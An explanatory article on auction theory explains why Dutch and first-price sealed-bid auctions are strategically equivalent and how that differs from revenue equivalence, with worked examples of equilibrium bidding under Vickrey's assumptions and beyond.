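# The equivalence of Dutch and first-price sealed-bid auctions: Vickrey's 1961 result and its assumptions

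## The four standard auctions and two kinds of equivalence

In an auction, buyers' bids determine who gets an item and at what price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), traces auctions back to ancient Babylon, but economists began studying them seriously only in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of their work starts from four formats: the Dutch auction, the first-price auction, the second-price auction and the English auction. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey pointed out in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that these two formats give bidders the same decision to make, which economists call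 strategic equivalence. The same paper contains a weaker result about what all four formats earn the seller on average, and readers often confuse it with strategic equivalence.

### One piano, three bidders

Suppose a school is selling an old piano that is worth 90 dollars to Ada, 75 to Ben and 30 to Chloe, meaning that each would pay up to that amount for it. Each knows their own value but not the others'.

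If the school holds an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. Chloe drops out at 30 and Ben at 75, so Ada gets the piano for 75 or slightly more, though she would have paid up to 90. The English auction is the most familiar format, and sellers on eBay use a version of it.

In a second-price auction, the three submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each does best to bid their full value. Ben's bid decides whether he wins, but someone else's bid sets the price he pays. If he bid less than his value of 75, he would pay the same price if he won, but he might lose the piano when he could have had it for less than 75. If he bid 95, he would beat Ada's 90, pay 90, and be 15 dollars worse off. So the bids are 90, 75 and 30, and Ada wins and pays 75.

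In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays their own bid, so anyone who hopes to gain must bid less than their full value. If Ada bids 60, Ben 50 and Chloe 20, Ada wins and pays 60. Governments award mining leases this way, and firms that buy services by tender use the reverse version, in which the lowest bid wins.

For the Dutch auction, the school needs a clock that shows a price. Vickrey described the one used in Dutch flower markets. A motor drives a pointer down from a prohibitively high price, and the first buyer to press a button stops the pointer and disconnects everybody else's button. The Aalsmeer flower auction sells around 20 million flowers a day by falling prices, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The school's clock starts at 150. Each bidder has a stopping price, at which they plan to press if nobody has pressed before. If those prices are 60 for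 Ada, 50 for Ben and 20 for Chloe, the clock runs down to 60, Ada presses, and she pays 60. Ben and Chloe never reveal their stopping prices.

Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, warns that investment bankers sometimes call the second-price auction a Dutch auction. A falling price does not by itself make an auction behave like a first-price one. Vickrey sketched a modified clock that would silently register the first bidder to press a button as the winner, then keep running until a second bidder pressed and set the price. On that clock Ada would press at 90 and pay 75, as in the second-price auction.

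### Why a first-price bidder bids below value

Ada's bid of 60 is a compromise. A lower bid would leave her with a larger gain if she won, but she would win less often. Suppose she reckons that a bid of 50 would win 56 times in a hundred, a bid of 60 would win 81 times, and a bid of 65 would win 95 times. The piano is worth 90 to her, so her average gains are:

| Ada's bid | Gain if she wins | Chance of winning | Average gain |
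|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 56% | 22.40 |
| 60 | 30 | 81% | 24.30 |
| 65 | 25 | 95% | 23.75 |
| 90 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The best of these bids is 60. The third column is the difficult one, because Ada has to predict how Ben and Chloe will bid, and their bids depend on how they expect her to bid. A bidder in a second-price auction can ignore what the others will do. Vickrey considered this a practical advantage, since it spares bidders from having to assess the whole market.

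The same table applies to the Dutch auction, with "stopping price" in place of "bid". If Ada stops the clock at 90, she is certain to get the piano, but her gain is zero. If she waits, she could gain something, but Ben might stop the clock first.

### What bidders know and what they want

To make a prediction from these trade-offs, an economist has to specify what the bidders know. Under *private values*, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and nothing the others know would change that. Ada wants the piano to play at home, so Ben's opinion of it doesn't affect its value to her. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, thought the assumption fit non-durable consumer goods best. It fits a painting badly because the buyer may want to resell it one day at an unknown price, may enjoy owning what others admire, or may wonder whether it is genuine.

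*Independent private values* are private values that are also statistically unrelated, so knowing Ada's figure does not help predict Ben's. Values can be private without being independent. If this make of piano has recently come into fashion and Ada's figure is high, Ben's is probably high too, even though neither would change their own figure on hearing the other's.

An object has a *common value* when it is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only partial information about what it is worth. The usual example is the right to drill for oil. The oil is the same whoever pumps it, but each company has run its own geological tests and would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results.

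Bidders' attitudes to risk also matter. A *risk-neutral* bidder cares only about the average money gain, so she values a coin toss for 60 dollars or nothing the same as 30 dollars for certain. The table above treats Ada as risk neutral. A more cautious Ada might well prefer to bid 65, giving up 55 cents of average gain for a much better chance of getting the piano.

A *bidding strategy* is a rule that turns what a bidder knows into a bid, such as "offer two-thirds of what it is worth to me". The bids of 60, 50 and 20 all follow that rule. An *equilibrium* is a set of such rules, one per bidder, such that no bidder can gain by changing rules while the others keep theirs. Bidding full value is not an equilibrium of the first-price auction, because every bidder would gain nothing, win or lose, and Ada could do better by bidding slightly less. By Vickrey's bid formula, the two-thirds rule is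 an equilibrium when there are three risk-neutral bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The table shows Ada's odds if Ben and Chloe follow this rule.

### The same plans or the same average price

Two auctions are *strategically equivalent* if each plan in one matches a plan in the other, and matching plans always give the same winner and price. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer and Strategic Similarity*, formally define this as a relabelling of each bidder's actions that leaves everybody's payoff unchanged, whatever combination of actions the bidders choose. In the piano auction, a sealed bid of $60 corresponds to a plan to stop the clock at $60. If the clock starts at $150 and falls by a dollar a second, this is the same as a plan to press the button after 90 seconds.

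The relabelling depends only on the rules of the two auctions. Suppose Ada is timid, Ben is bidding mostly to spite her, and Chloe has no idea what a piano is worth. They will probably choose different numbers from before, but in either auction the bidder with the highest number still wins and pays that number. Milgrom and Weber note in a footnote that the argument requires no assumption about what the outcomes are worth to the bidders, and that a bidder need not even know the object's value. The textbook chapter *Dutch Auction*, published by LibreTexts, adds that the result still holds with correlated information and risk aversion.

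The equivalence concerns who wins and at what price, not how long the sale takes. It also compares bidders' plans, and only evidence about people can show whether they stick to those plans while a clock is running.

With private values, the English and second-price auctions lead to the same winner and the same price, as they did for the piano, but Milgrom and Weber call this equivalence weaker than the one between the Dutch and first-price auctions. A bidder in an English auction can watch others drop out and react, so some plans in that auction have no counterpart in a sealed-bid auction. Ada has no use for such plans if she knows what the piano is worth to her. But an oil company that sees a rival drop out early learns something about the rival's geological tests, and may want to drop out sooner itself. This cannot happen in a Dutch auction, because the first visible act of any bidder ends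 the sale.

*Revenue equivalence* is a claim about averages. Two auctions are revenue equivalent if they give the seller the same price on average in equilibrium. In a single sale the prices can be far apart, as Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, notes of the first-price and second-price auctions. Compare the sale above with one in which Ben values the piano at only 40:

| Auction | Price if Ben's value is 75 | Price if Ben's value is 40 |
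|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 60 | 60 |
| First-price | 60 | 60 |
| Second-price | 75 | 40 |
| English | 75 | 40 |

The Dutch and first-price auctions have the same result in both columns because Ada's planned bid is the same in both auctions and Ben's is always lower. The second-price auction brings in more than the first-price auction in one column and less in the other. Over many sales these differences average out, provided the assumptions behind the two-thirds rule hold. If Ada's 90 is the highest of the three values, the other two are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 90, and the higher of them averages 60, which is what she bids in the first-price auction.

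The cancelling depends on those assumptions. Vickrey proved special cases of a general theorem that Roger Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, proved in 1981. In Klemperer's version, a fixed number of risk-neutral bidders each hold a piece of private information, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. All auctions then yield the same average revenue if they always give the object to the bidder with the highest draw and leave a bidder with the lowest possible draw expecting no gain. Most introductions state the theorem for independent private values, but Klemperer's version also covers common values if the bidders' pieces of information are independent.

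The revenue equivalence theorem also covers a contest in which every bidder pays their own bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, which is roughly how lobbying works. The average revenue is the same as in an English auction, but the best bidding strategy is different.

Relaxing the assumptions breaks revenue equivalence among the four formats, but the Dutch and first-price auctions remain strategically equivalent and so still earn the same revenue as each other. If bidders are risk averse, they bid higher in a first-price auction to improve their chances of winning but still bid their full value in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction earns the seller more. If, when one bidder's estimate is high, the others' tend to be high too, Milgrom and Weber found that the second-price auction earns more on average than the first-price auction, and that the English auction generally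 earns more than both when bidders are unsure of their values.

Independence and risk neutrality are conditions for revenue equivalence, not for the strategic equivalence of the Dutch and first-price auctions. The conditions are easy to confuse because good sources present the two results side by side. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists Vickrey's assumptions of independence, risk neutrality and identical distributions immediately before the strategic equivalence, so a reader could easily take them as its premises. Milgrom and Weber introduce the strategic equivalence as the first of seven conclusions from the independent private values model, and correct that impression only in their footnote.

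### What Vickrey was looking for

Vickrey (1914–1996) was born in Victoria, British Columbia, and taught at Columbia University from 1946. He spent most of his career on practical public questions such as income tax, subway fares and road congestion. He shared the 1996 Nobel memorial prize in economics with James Mirrlees and died three days after the announcement. In *William S. Vickrey*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Drèze (1998) found it surprising that Vickrey still, at the end of his life, called his auction work "one of my digressions into abstract economics".

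Vickrey's 1961 paper began with a question about government intervention. The economist A. P. Lerner had suggested that a state agency might restore efficient prices in markets with too few traders, but had not made clear how. Vickrey saw that the agency would need honest reports of sellers' costs and of what the goods were worth to buyers, and that both sides could hope to move the price in their favour by understating how much they would trade. He worked out payment terms under which no trader could gain by misreporting. The serious drawback was that the agency would have to pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

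The case of a single indivisible object looked more promising. The English auction sold the object to the person who valued it most, at about the second-highest value, without requiring bidders to guess. The Dutch auction did require guesswork, and Vickrey thought it likely to fail to give the object to the bidder who valued it most when bidders differed a good deal from one another. He wrote that the ordinary way of awarding a contract by sealed tender "is isomorphic with the Dutch auction", meaning that the two have the same structure and can be analysed in the same way. Vickrey stated this equivalence in a couple of sentences and used it to argue that sealed tenders shared the Dutch auction's weaknesses. He then looked for a sealed procedure that would match the English auction, which led him to the second-price rule.

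All of this depended on knowing how rational bidders would bid as the price fell in a Dutch auction. To work this out, Vickrey modelled the auction as a game in which each player draws a value at random from a distribution that everyone knows.

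## Vickrey's own case: bidders with values drawn at random

### A parlour game without a clock

To analyse the Dutch auction, Vickrey replaced it with a parlour game. Each player draws a card from a deck, and the card shows what the prize is worth to that player. Everyone knows the make-up of every deck, but each player sees only their own card. The players then bid without knowing one another's bids. The highest bidder receives the difference between their value and their bid, the others receive nothing, and a random draw settles ties. The decks may differ, so everyone may know that one player is more likely than another to value the prize highly.

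Vickrey introduced this game as a model of the Dutch auction, but it is a first-price auction, with no falling price. It can represent the Dutch auction because a bidder who waits for the price to fall learns only that nobody has stopped the auction yet, and a bidder who chooses a stopping price in advance has already allowed for that.

Vickrey did not spell this step out. He built the equivalence into the model, so he could state it for sealed tenders five pages later without a theorem or proof. Later accounts credit him with more. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, writes that he "showed" the two auctions to be strategically equivalent. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, calls the equivalence a remarkable discovery and supplies the missing step by reading each sealed bid as the time at which the bidder plans to accept the falling price.

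In the 1961 paper, Vickrey replaced the auction with the game before he assumed identical decks or risk neutrality. When he set up the game, he said nothing about attitudes to risk and explicitly allowed the decks to differ. He added the two assumptions only afterwards, to derive a bid formula for one simple case.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, nobody could analyse auctions rigorously while the theory of non-cooperative games covered only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Auctions are not zero-sum because they create value by moving an object to someone who can make better use of it. John Nash removed the zero-sum restriction in his 1950 dissertation, and the Academy credits Vickrey and John Harsanyi with extending Nash's framework to players who hold private information.

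Vickrey complained that the general theory of games offered "an embarrassingly rich set of answers". He therefore ruled out collusion, side payments and signalling, and took Nash's equilibrium as the solution. He suggested that a player might work out the others' bidding rules by watching many rounds or by reading an analysis such as his own. However, the player needs to know only the probability of each rival bid. Vickrey noted that at least one equilibrium always exists, but finding one requires extremely difficult mathematics except in the simplest cases.

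### Bidders with the same deck

In the simplest case, N risk-neutral bidders draw their values independently from the same uniform distribution, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If v is a bidder's value and b the bid, Vickrey's equilibrium rule is

b = (N − 1)v / N.

Two bidders each bid half their value, three bid two-thirds, and ten bid nine-tenths.

To check the rule, suppose that everyone else follows it and that one bidder, with value v, is free to bid any amount b. A rival with value w bids (N − 1)w/N, which is less than b whenever w is less than Nb/(N − 1). Because w is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance of this is simply Nb/(N − 1). (A bid of (N − 1)/N already wins for certain, so nobody has a reason to go higher.) The bidder has to beat N − 1 rivals, and since their draws are independent, the chances multiply. The average gain is

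(v − b) × [Nb / (N − 1)]^(N − 1).

The part that contains only N is a constant and does not affect the choice, so the best bid is the one that maximises (v − b)b^(N − 1). The slope of this expression is

b^(N − 2) × [(N − 1)v − Nb].

The slope is positive when b is below (N − 1)v/N and negative when b is above it, so (N − 1)v/N is the best bid. A bidder therefore does best to follow the rule when the others follow it, which makes the rule an equilibrium.

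With three bidders and a value of 0.6, the rule gives a bid of 0.4. That bid beats a given rival if the rival's value is below 0.6, so it beats both of them 36% of the time. The gain from winning is 0.2, so the average gain is 0.072. Bidding 0.35 would lower the average gain to 0.069, and bidding 0.45 would lower it to 0.068.

The assumption that values are uniform gives the bidder's chance of beating one rival. Independence lets the bidder multiply those chances to get the chance of beating all rivals, and risk neutrality lets the bidder multiply the money gain from winning by the chance of winning.

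The calculation shows that the rule is an equilibrium but does not prove Vickrey's statement that it is the only one. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, report more generally that the first-price auction has a single equilibrium whenever all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and that the bidder with the highest value always wins in it.

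### Equal averages and unequal spread

In the Dutch auction, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays (N − 1)/N of it. The highest of N uniform values averages N/(N + 1), so the average price is (N − 1)/(N + 1). The price in an English auction is the second-highest value, which also averages (N − 1)/(N + 1). With three bidders, the highest value averages 3/4, so the Dutch price averages two-thirds of that, or 1/2, and the second-highest value also averages 1/2.

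Vickrey went on to compare how far prices scatter around that average. He measured the scatter by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For three bidders his formulas give:

| Three bidders, values from 0 to 1 | Dutch or first-price | English |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variance of the price | 1/60 | 1/20 |
| Highest possible price | 2/3 | 1 |
| Winner's average gain | 1/4 | 1/4 |
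| Variance of the winner's gain | 1/240 | 3/80 |

With N bidders, the variance of the price is 2N/(N − 1) times as large in the English auction as in the Dutch. This ratio is three for three bidders and close to two for a large number. The variance of the winner's gain is N² times as large in the English auction. If there are three bidders and the piano's value to each can be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the standard deviation of the price (the square root of the variance) is about 13 dollars in the Dutch auction and 22 in the English one.

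The winner's gain varies so little in the Dutch auction because each bidder decides in advance what fraction of their value they will gain if they win. In the English auction, the gain depends on how close the runner-up's value is to the winner's.

Vickrey concluded that the Dutch auction was slightly better for anyone who dislikes risk, but he considered risk aversion only when judging his results, not when deriving them. This matters because risk-averse bidders would not follow the (N − 1)/N rule.

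### One bidder whose value everyone knows

The bidders' values may be drawn from different distributions, in which case the bid formula and the equal averages both fail. Vickrey first tried two bidders with uniform values over different ranges. Suppose Ben's value lies anywhere from 0 to 1 and Ada's anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and both draw 0.6. Ben knows there is only a 20% chance that Ada's value is below 0.6, while Ada knows there is a 60% chance that Ben's is. Ada can therefore bid further below her value than Ben can, so he might outbid her even if his value were a little lower than hers.

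The object always goes to the bidder who values it most only if bidders with equal values make equal bids. Vickrey showed that this is inconsistent with the equilibrium conditions unless the two bidders' ranges of values start at the same point. Even then, equal bidding breaks down if one range extends further than the other, because the bidder with the longer range has no reason to bid more than slightly above the rival's highest bid. Vickrey could not solve for the actual bids. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solved for them for any two uniform ranges, with or without a minimum bid.

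To get at least one complete answer, Vickrey simplified further. Ben still draws his value from 0 to 1 and keeps it to himself, but Ada's value is a fixed number, a, which both of them know. In Vickrey's worked example, a is 0.8.

Ada now has to randomise. If she always bid 0.5, say, Ben would bid a hair more whenever his value was above 0.5, and she would want to change her bid. In equilibrium she picks her bid at random from the range between 0.4 and 0.64. Ben has no need to randomise, because his value is already random from Ada's point of view. He bids

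b = a − a²/(4v),

which is 0.8 − 0.16/v in the example. If his value is below 0.4, he has no chance of a profitable win, and it hardly matters what he bids.

Ben's rule leaves Ada indifferent among all the bids in her range. If she bids x, she wins when Ben bids less than x, which happens with probability 0.16/(0.8 − x) under his rule. She gains 0.8 − x if she wins, so her expected gain is 0.16 for every x in the range. As long as Ben never bids above his value, a bid of 0.4 guarantees her at least that expected gain, because it wins at least 40% of the time and gains her 0.4 when it wins. Vickrey found other solutions to the equations but set them aside as precarious because, at some values, Ben would have to bid more than the object is worth to him.

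Vickrey's formula for Ada's random bids gives Ben's chance of winning at each value:

| Ben's value | Ben's bid | Chance that Ben beats Ada | Winner in an English auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 11% | Ada |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 47% | Ada |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 72% | Ada |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 95% | Ben |

When Ben values the object at 0.6 and Ada values it at 0.8, Ben wins almost half the time. Over all of Ben's possible values, the bidder with the lower value wins roughly 18 sales out of 100. In Jin and Lu's analysis of the same game with Ada's value at 1, Ben wins 55% of the time when his value is 0.75. That version has infinitely many equilibria, and in every one the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

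The formulas also show who gains from which format when a is 0.8:

| Average result | Dutch or first-price | English or second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the seller | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ada's gain | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Ben's gain | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The seller does better in the Dutch auction here, but Vickrey found that this holds only when a is above about 0.43. If a is 0.8, Ben usually has the lower value, and in an English auction he may drop out at 0.2 and let Ada have the object at that price. In the Dutch auction she never pays less than 0.4, because she cannot tell how low his value is. If a is 0.3, Ben usually has the higher value, and in an English auction Ada's bidding makes him pay 0.3 in seven sales out of ten. In the Dutch auction neither bids above 0.28.

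The difference in revenue can be large in extreme cases. Jin and Lu show that when Ada's value is 2, in equilibrium she always bids 1 and always wins, so the seller receives 1. An English auction would bring in only Ben's value, which averages 0.5.

The Dutch and first-price auctions are still equivalent here. Ada can choose a random stopping price just as she chooses a random sealed bid, and Ben's formula applies to both auctions.

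Vickrey extrapolated "rather boldly", in his own words, that the Dutch auction would come close to the best allocation among similar and sophisticated bidders and would be relatively inefficient elsewhere. Jin and Lu later proved that in any equilibrium of a first-price auction with independent private values, the winner's value averages at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of what it would average if the object always went to the bidder who valued it most. Earlier work had placed this worst case between 74.3% and 86.9%. The worst case resembles Vickrey's example in having one bidder whose high value everybody knows, but it has many weaker bidders instead of Ben alone. When Ada's value is 0.8 in Vickrey's example, the loss is under 3%. Vickrey was right that the Dutch auction can misallocate the object, but the loss is smaller than the frequency of wrong winners suggests, because when Ben wins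 wrongly, his value is usually not far below Ada's.

### From the Dutch auction to the second-price rule

Vickrey thought sealed tenders mattered more than open auctions, because buyers and sellers used them for construction contracts, property and issues of securities. The equivalence meant that the misallocation he had found in the Dutch auction also affected sealed tenders, so he looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would match the English auction.

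A bidder in an English auction with private values needs to decide only the price at which to drop out. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits that price in writing, and the winner pays what they would have paid in the English auction.

Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid, and found that this would not be better than charging the second-highest. Bidders would bid more than their value, since a high bid would often win at a lower price, and they would have to weigh this against the risk of winning at a loss. The best bid would then depend on what the others did, as in a first-price auction.

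Vickrey expected most sales to benefit from a change to the second-price rule. More bidders might turn up if they faced less guesswork, which would also help the seller. He was more guarded about unequal bidders, suggesting from a single example that the change would hurt those who knew a lot about their rivals and help those who knew little. In that example, Ben knows Ada's value exactly, while Ada knows only the range of Ben's. The change doubles her average gain and cuts his by more than two-thirds. The seller loses too, because the poorly informed bidder is more likely to win.

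Stamp dealers had arrived at the same rule long before Vickrey. Dealers in small American towns began selling stamps by post around 1877, and Lucking-Reiley found that these early sales were first-price auctions. In 1893 the firm of Wainwright & Lewis in Northampton, Massachusetts, announced that, contrary to custom, it would hold "a genuine AUCTION sale" by post, in which each lot would sell for 1 to 10 cents above the second-highest bid. In 1897 William P. Brown, a New York dealer, explained to customers that if the offers for a lot were $1.60, $2 and $10, the $10 bidder would win and pay $2.10, the lowest price at which that bidder could have bought it with all the competitors in the room. A collector of stamp catalogues estimated that at least several hundred firms had used the rule before 1961. Like Vickrey, the dealers wanted a sealed sale that would reproduce an English auction, but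 they do not seem to have needed a comparison with the Dutch auction to devise one.

Public sellers have found the rule harder to defend. New Zealand used it to sell radio spectrum in 1989 and 1990 without setting minimum prices. Sönmez recounts that one bidder offered 100,000 New Zealand dollars and paid 6, the amount of the next-highest bid. The government switched to first-price auctions in 1991. First-price auctions have also spread in online advertising. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) attributes this to their relative transparency, since bidders know beforehand what they will pay if they win.

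### A Dutch clock with a second-price rule

Vickrey also worked in reverse, asking what kind of clock would match the second-price auction. His answer was the rewired clock, on which the first press silently picks the buyer and the second stops the pointer and sets the price.

Each bidder does best to press when the price reaches their full value, but only if the first press stays hidden. A bidder who knew that somebody else had already won would have nothing to gain from pressing at that price, and might press at once out of spite or not press at all.

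Vickrey conceded that bidders would need practice to time their presses on a fast clock. He suggested an even faster machine on which each bidder would set a dial to any price and the circuitry would find the two highest settings. This machine would have no falling price, so it would be a sealed-bid auction conducted by wire.

Mishra and Parkes (2009), in *Multi-Item Vickrey-Dutch Auctions*, extended the rewired clock to sales of several objects. Their designs cover different objects when each buyer wants only one, and identical objects when each additional unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. In both, bidding honestly is best for a bidder whatever the others' values are, provided the others also bid honestly. In their simulations, when objects typically sold for more than their median value to the buyers, falling-price auctions finished faster than rising-price ones and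 required bidders to reveal less, because the price then had less far to fall.

### Which result uses which assumption

Vickrey's conclusions rest on different parts of his model:

| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The Dutch and first-price auctions are strategically equivalent | The rules alone: the highest number wins and sets the price, and nobody sees a rival's bid before the sale is over |
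| Each bidder bids (N − 1)/N of their value | Equilibrium play by a known number of risk-neutral bidders, with independent private values uniform from 0 to the same maximum |
| The Dutch and English auctions have the same average price, and the Dutch price varies less by a factor of 2N/(N − 1) | The same assumptions as the bid formula |
| The Dutch auction can give the object to the wrong bidder in equilibrium | Bidders who draw from different distributions |
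| The Dutch auction earns more than the English only if a is above about 0.43 | Two risk-neutral bidders in equilibrium, one with a known value a and the other with a private value uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Bidding full value is best in a second-price auction | Private values and no collusion |

The equal average price, though not the factor of 2N/(N − 1), also holds under the weaker conditions of the later revenue equivalence theorem.

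## The general proof, tested on an object of unknown value

The proof is short because the equivalence of the Dutch and first-price auctions depends only on their rules. Milgrom (2005) gives the proof in one sentence in *Economics 136*, a set of lecture slides.

### The proof step by step

A bidder with a complete plan for a Dutch auction has decided whether to press the button at each price on the clock. If Ada would press at 60, the sale ends at 60 or higher, so it makes no difference whether she would also have pressed at 55 or 20. Two plans with the same highest pressing price therefore always have the same effect. This means one number, her stopping price, is enough to describe her plan, just as one bid is enough to describe a plan in a first-price auction.

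Now let the clock start at a price b̄ and fall at speed r. A sealed bid of b matches a plan to press at time

t = (b̄ − b)/r.

If the clock starts at 100 dollars and falls by 2 dollars a second, a sealed bid of 60 dollars matches a plan to press after 20 seconds. Every bid from 0 to b̄ has exactly one matching time, and staying out of the sealed auction matches never pressing.

A higher bid means an earlier time, so the highest bidder in the sealed-bid auction is the first to press in the Dutch auction. At time t the clock shows b̄ − rt = b, so the winner also pays the same price. If two bidders tie, using the same tie-breaking rule in both auctions gives the same winner.

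The two auctions must therefore also have the same equilibria. Translating every bid in a first-price equilibrium into its stopping time gives an equilibrium of the Dutch auction. If Ada could gain in the Dutch auction by pressing at another moment, she could gain in the first-price auction by switching to the matching bid, because both switches lead to the same winner and price. But in an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by switching bids. The argument also works in the other direction, and it covers bidders who choose their bids at random.

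None of these steps refers to what the object is worth, so the argument needs no "assumptions about the values to the bidders", in the words of Milgrom and Weber's footnote. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a study of auctions among blockchain traders, adds that the values may be correlated in any way, because a Dutch clock reveals nothing before the sale.

### What a bidder learns while the price falls

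A Dutch bidder who has watched the price fall from 100 to 50 knows that nobody bid 51 or more, which a bidder who posted a sealed bid that morning does not know. The clock still reveals nothing that would help the Dutch bidder choose a better price than one chosen in advance.

In Vickrey's simplest case, three risk-neutral bidders have independent values between 0 and 1. Two plan to stop the clock at two-thirds of their value, and the third has a value of 0.6. Suppose the clock has reached 0.50 and nobody has stopped it. Before the sale, the chance of this was 56.25%, because both rivals had to have values below 0.75.

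| Stopping price | Gain if it wins | Chance of winning, before the sale | Average gain, before the sale | Chance of winning, with the clock at 0.50 | Average gain, with the clock at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 56% | 0.056 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 46% | 0.068 | 81% | 0.122 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.072 | 64% | 0.128 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.069 | 49% | 0.123 |

The news raises the bidder's average gain from every remaining option. But each figure in the last column is the earlier average gain divided by 0.5625. Dividing all the gains by the same number doesn't change which option is best, so the bidder still waits for 0.40.

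The same thing happens with any utility function. Let q be the chance, judged before the sale, that the clock reaches the current price unsold. Let U(p) be the expected utility of stopping at some lower price p, judged once the clock has got this far. Before the sale, the expected utility of that plan was

K + q × U(p),

where K comes from the cases in which somebody buys at a higher price. If losing has a utility of zero, K is zero and the news simply divides everything by q. If Ben hates to see Ada win, K is not zero, but it is the same for all of his remaining plans, so it does not affect his choice among them. Bidders who do not rank gambles by expected utility can behave differently, since this sum need not describe their preferences.

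A sealed bidder makes the same comparison without the clock. The choice between bidding 0.45 and 0.40 matters only if neither rival has bid more than 0.45, because otherwise either bid would lose. The bidder can therefore compare the two as if neither rival had bid more than 0.45, which is what a Dutch bidder would know when the clock reached that price.

### The stopping price from the clock side

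The last section derived the bid of 0.40 from the sealed auction. A bidder can also reach it by asking, at each price, whether to wait a little longer.

Suppose N bidders follow Vickrey's rule, the clock shows p, and a bidder with value v thinks of waiting until the price has fallen by a small amount d. Waiting saves d if nobody else presses. Each rival who has not pressed has a stopping price below p, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to p, so the chance that this rival presses during the wait is d/p. With N − 1 rivals the chance is about (N − 1)d/p, and the bidder would then lose a gain of v − p. The expected loss equals the saving when

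(v − p)(N − 1)/p = 1.

With three bidders and a value of 0.6, this gives p = 0.4. At a price of 0.50, waiting for the price to fall another 0.01 carries a 4% risk of losing a gain of 0.10. The expected loss is 0.004, less than the 0.01 saved, so waiting is better. At 0.40, there is a 5% risk of losing 0.20, so the expected loss is 0.01, the same as the saving. Below 0.40, the expected loss is greater than the saving.

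For any number of bidders, the solution is p = (N − 1)v/N, Vickrey's formula.

### Bidders who dislike risk

Cautious bidders also choose the same price in both formats, so the equivalence does not need risk neutrality. Suppose each of the three bidders has a utility equal to the square root of the money gained, so that a gain four times as large is only twice as good. The equilibrium bid in both formats then rises from two-thirds of a bidder's value to four-fifths.

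In the sealed auction, a bid of b has probability (b/0.8)² of beating two rivals who follow this rule. The best bid maximises √(v − b) × b², which gives b = 4v/5. A bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48.

When the clock reaches 0.48, the same bidder can stop it and gain 0.12, which gives a utility of 0.346. Waiting for the price to fall by another 0.01 would raise the utility by about 0.014. But there is a 4.2% risk that a rival presses first, so waiting also carries an expected loss of 4.2% of 0.346, or about 0.014. Since the expected loss offsets the gain from waiting, the bidder stops the clock at 0.48.

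The bid thus rises from 0.40 to 0.48 in both the Dutch and first-price auctions. The bidder wins no more often, because the rivals have raised their bids too, and the bidder's average money gain falls from 0.072 to 0.043. The seller's average price rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in these two auctions but stays at 0.50 in the other two formats.

Milgrom and Weber derive the general rule for independent private values. If g = v − b is the gain from winning, the bid rises with the bidder's value at the rate

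b′(v) = [u(g)/u′(g)] × [f(v)/F(v)],

where F(v) is the probability that every rival's value is below v and f(v) is the corresponding density. For a risk-neutral bidder, u(g)/u′(g) is just g. For the square root it is 2g, and for any risk-averse bidder it is at least g, so cautious bidders bid more.

### Values that move together

Dropping independence changes the bids in the same way in both formats. In an example from Milgrom and Weber, two bidders have private values. With probability one half, both draw their values from the range 0 to 1, and otherwise both draw from 1 to 2. The values are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high value for one bidder makes a high value for the other more likely.

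A risk-neutral bidder with a value of 1.6 knows that the rival's value is above 1, and bids 1.3. If the two values were independent and could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the same bidder would bid only 0.8. In the Dutch auction, a bidder still waiting when the clock reaches 1.3 knows that the rival's stopping price is between 1 and 1.3. Waiting for the price to fall another 0.01 carries a one-in-thirty risk of losing a gain of 0.3. The expected loss is therefore 0.01, the same as the saving, so the bidder also stops the clock at 1.3.

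### An object whose value nobody knows

A common value is a harder test, because a Dutch bidder then learns about the object's value as the price falls. Suppose two risk-neutral oil companies have each surveyed a different half of an oil field. Each survey shows the value of that half, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other half. The whole field is worth the sum of the two values to whichever company wins it. Each company knows only the value of the half it surveyed, which is called its *signal*.

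In equilibrium, each company bids its own signal. To check this for the sealed auction, suppose that the rival does so and that a company with signal x bids b. It wins if the rival's signal is below b, which has probability b. In that case the rival's half is worth b/2 on average, so the average gain from winning is x + b/2 − b, or x − b/2. Multiplying by the chance of winning gives

bx − b²/2,

which is highest at b = x.

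Suppose the clock price has reached p and the rival has not pressed. The rival's signal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to p, so if the company waits for the price to fall by d, the rival buys first with probability d/p. In that case the rival's half is worth about p and the whole field about x + p, so the company has missed a gain of about x by not buying at p. The expected loss from waiting is about xd/p and the saving is d. These are equal when p = x, so the company should stop the clock there.

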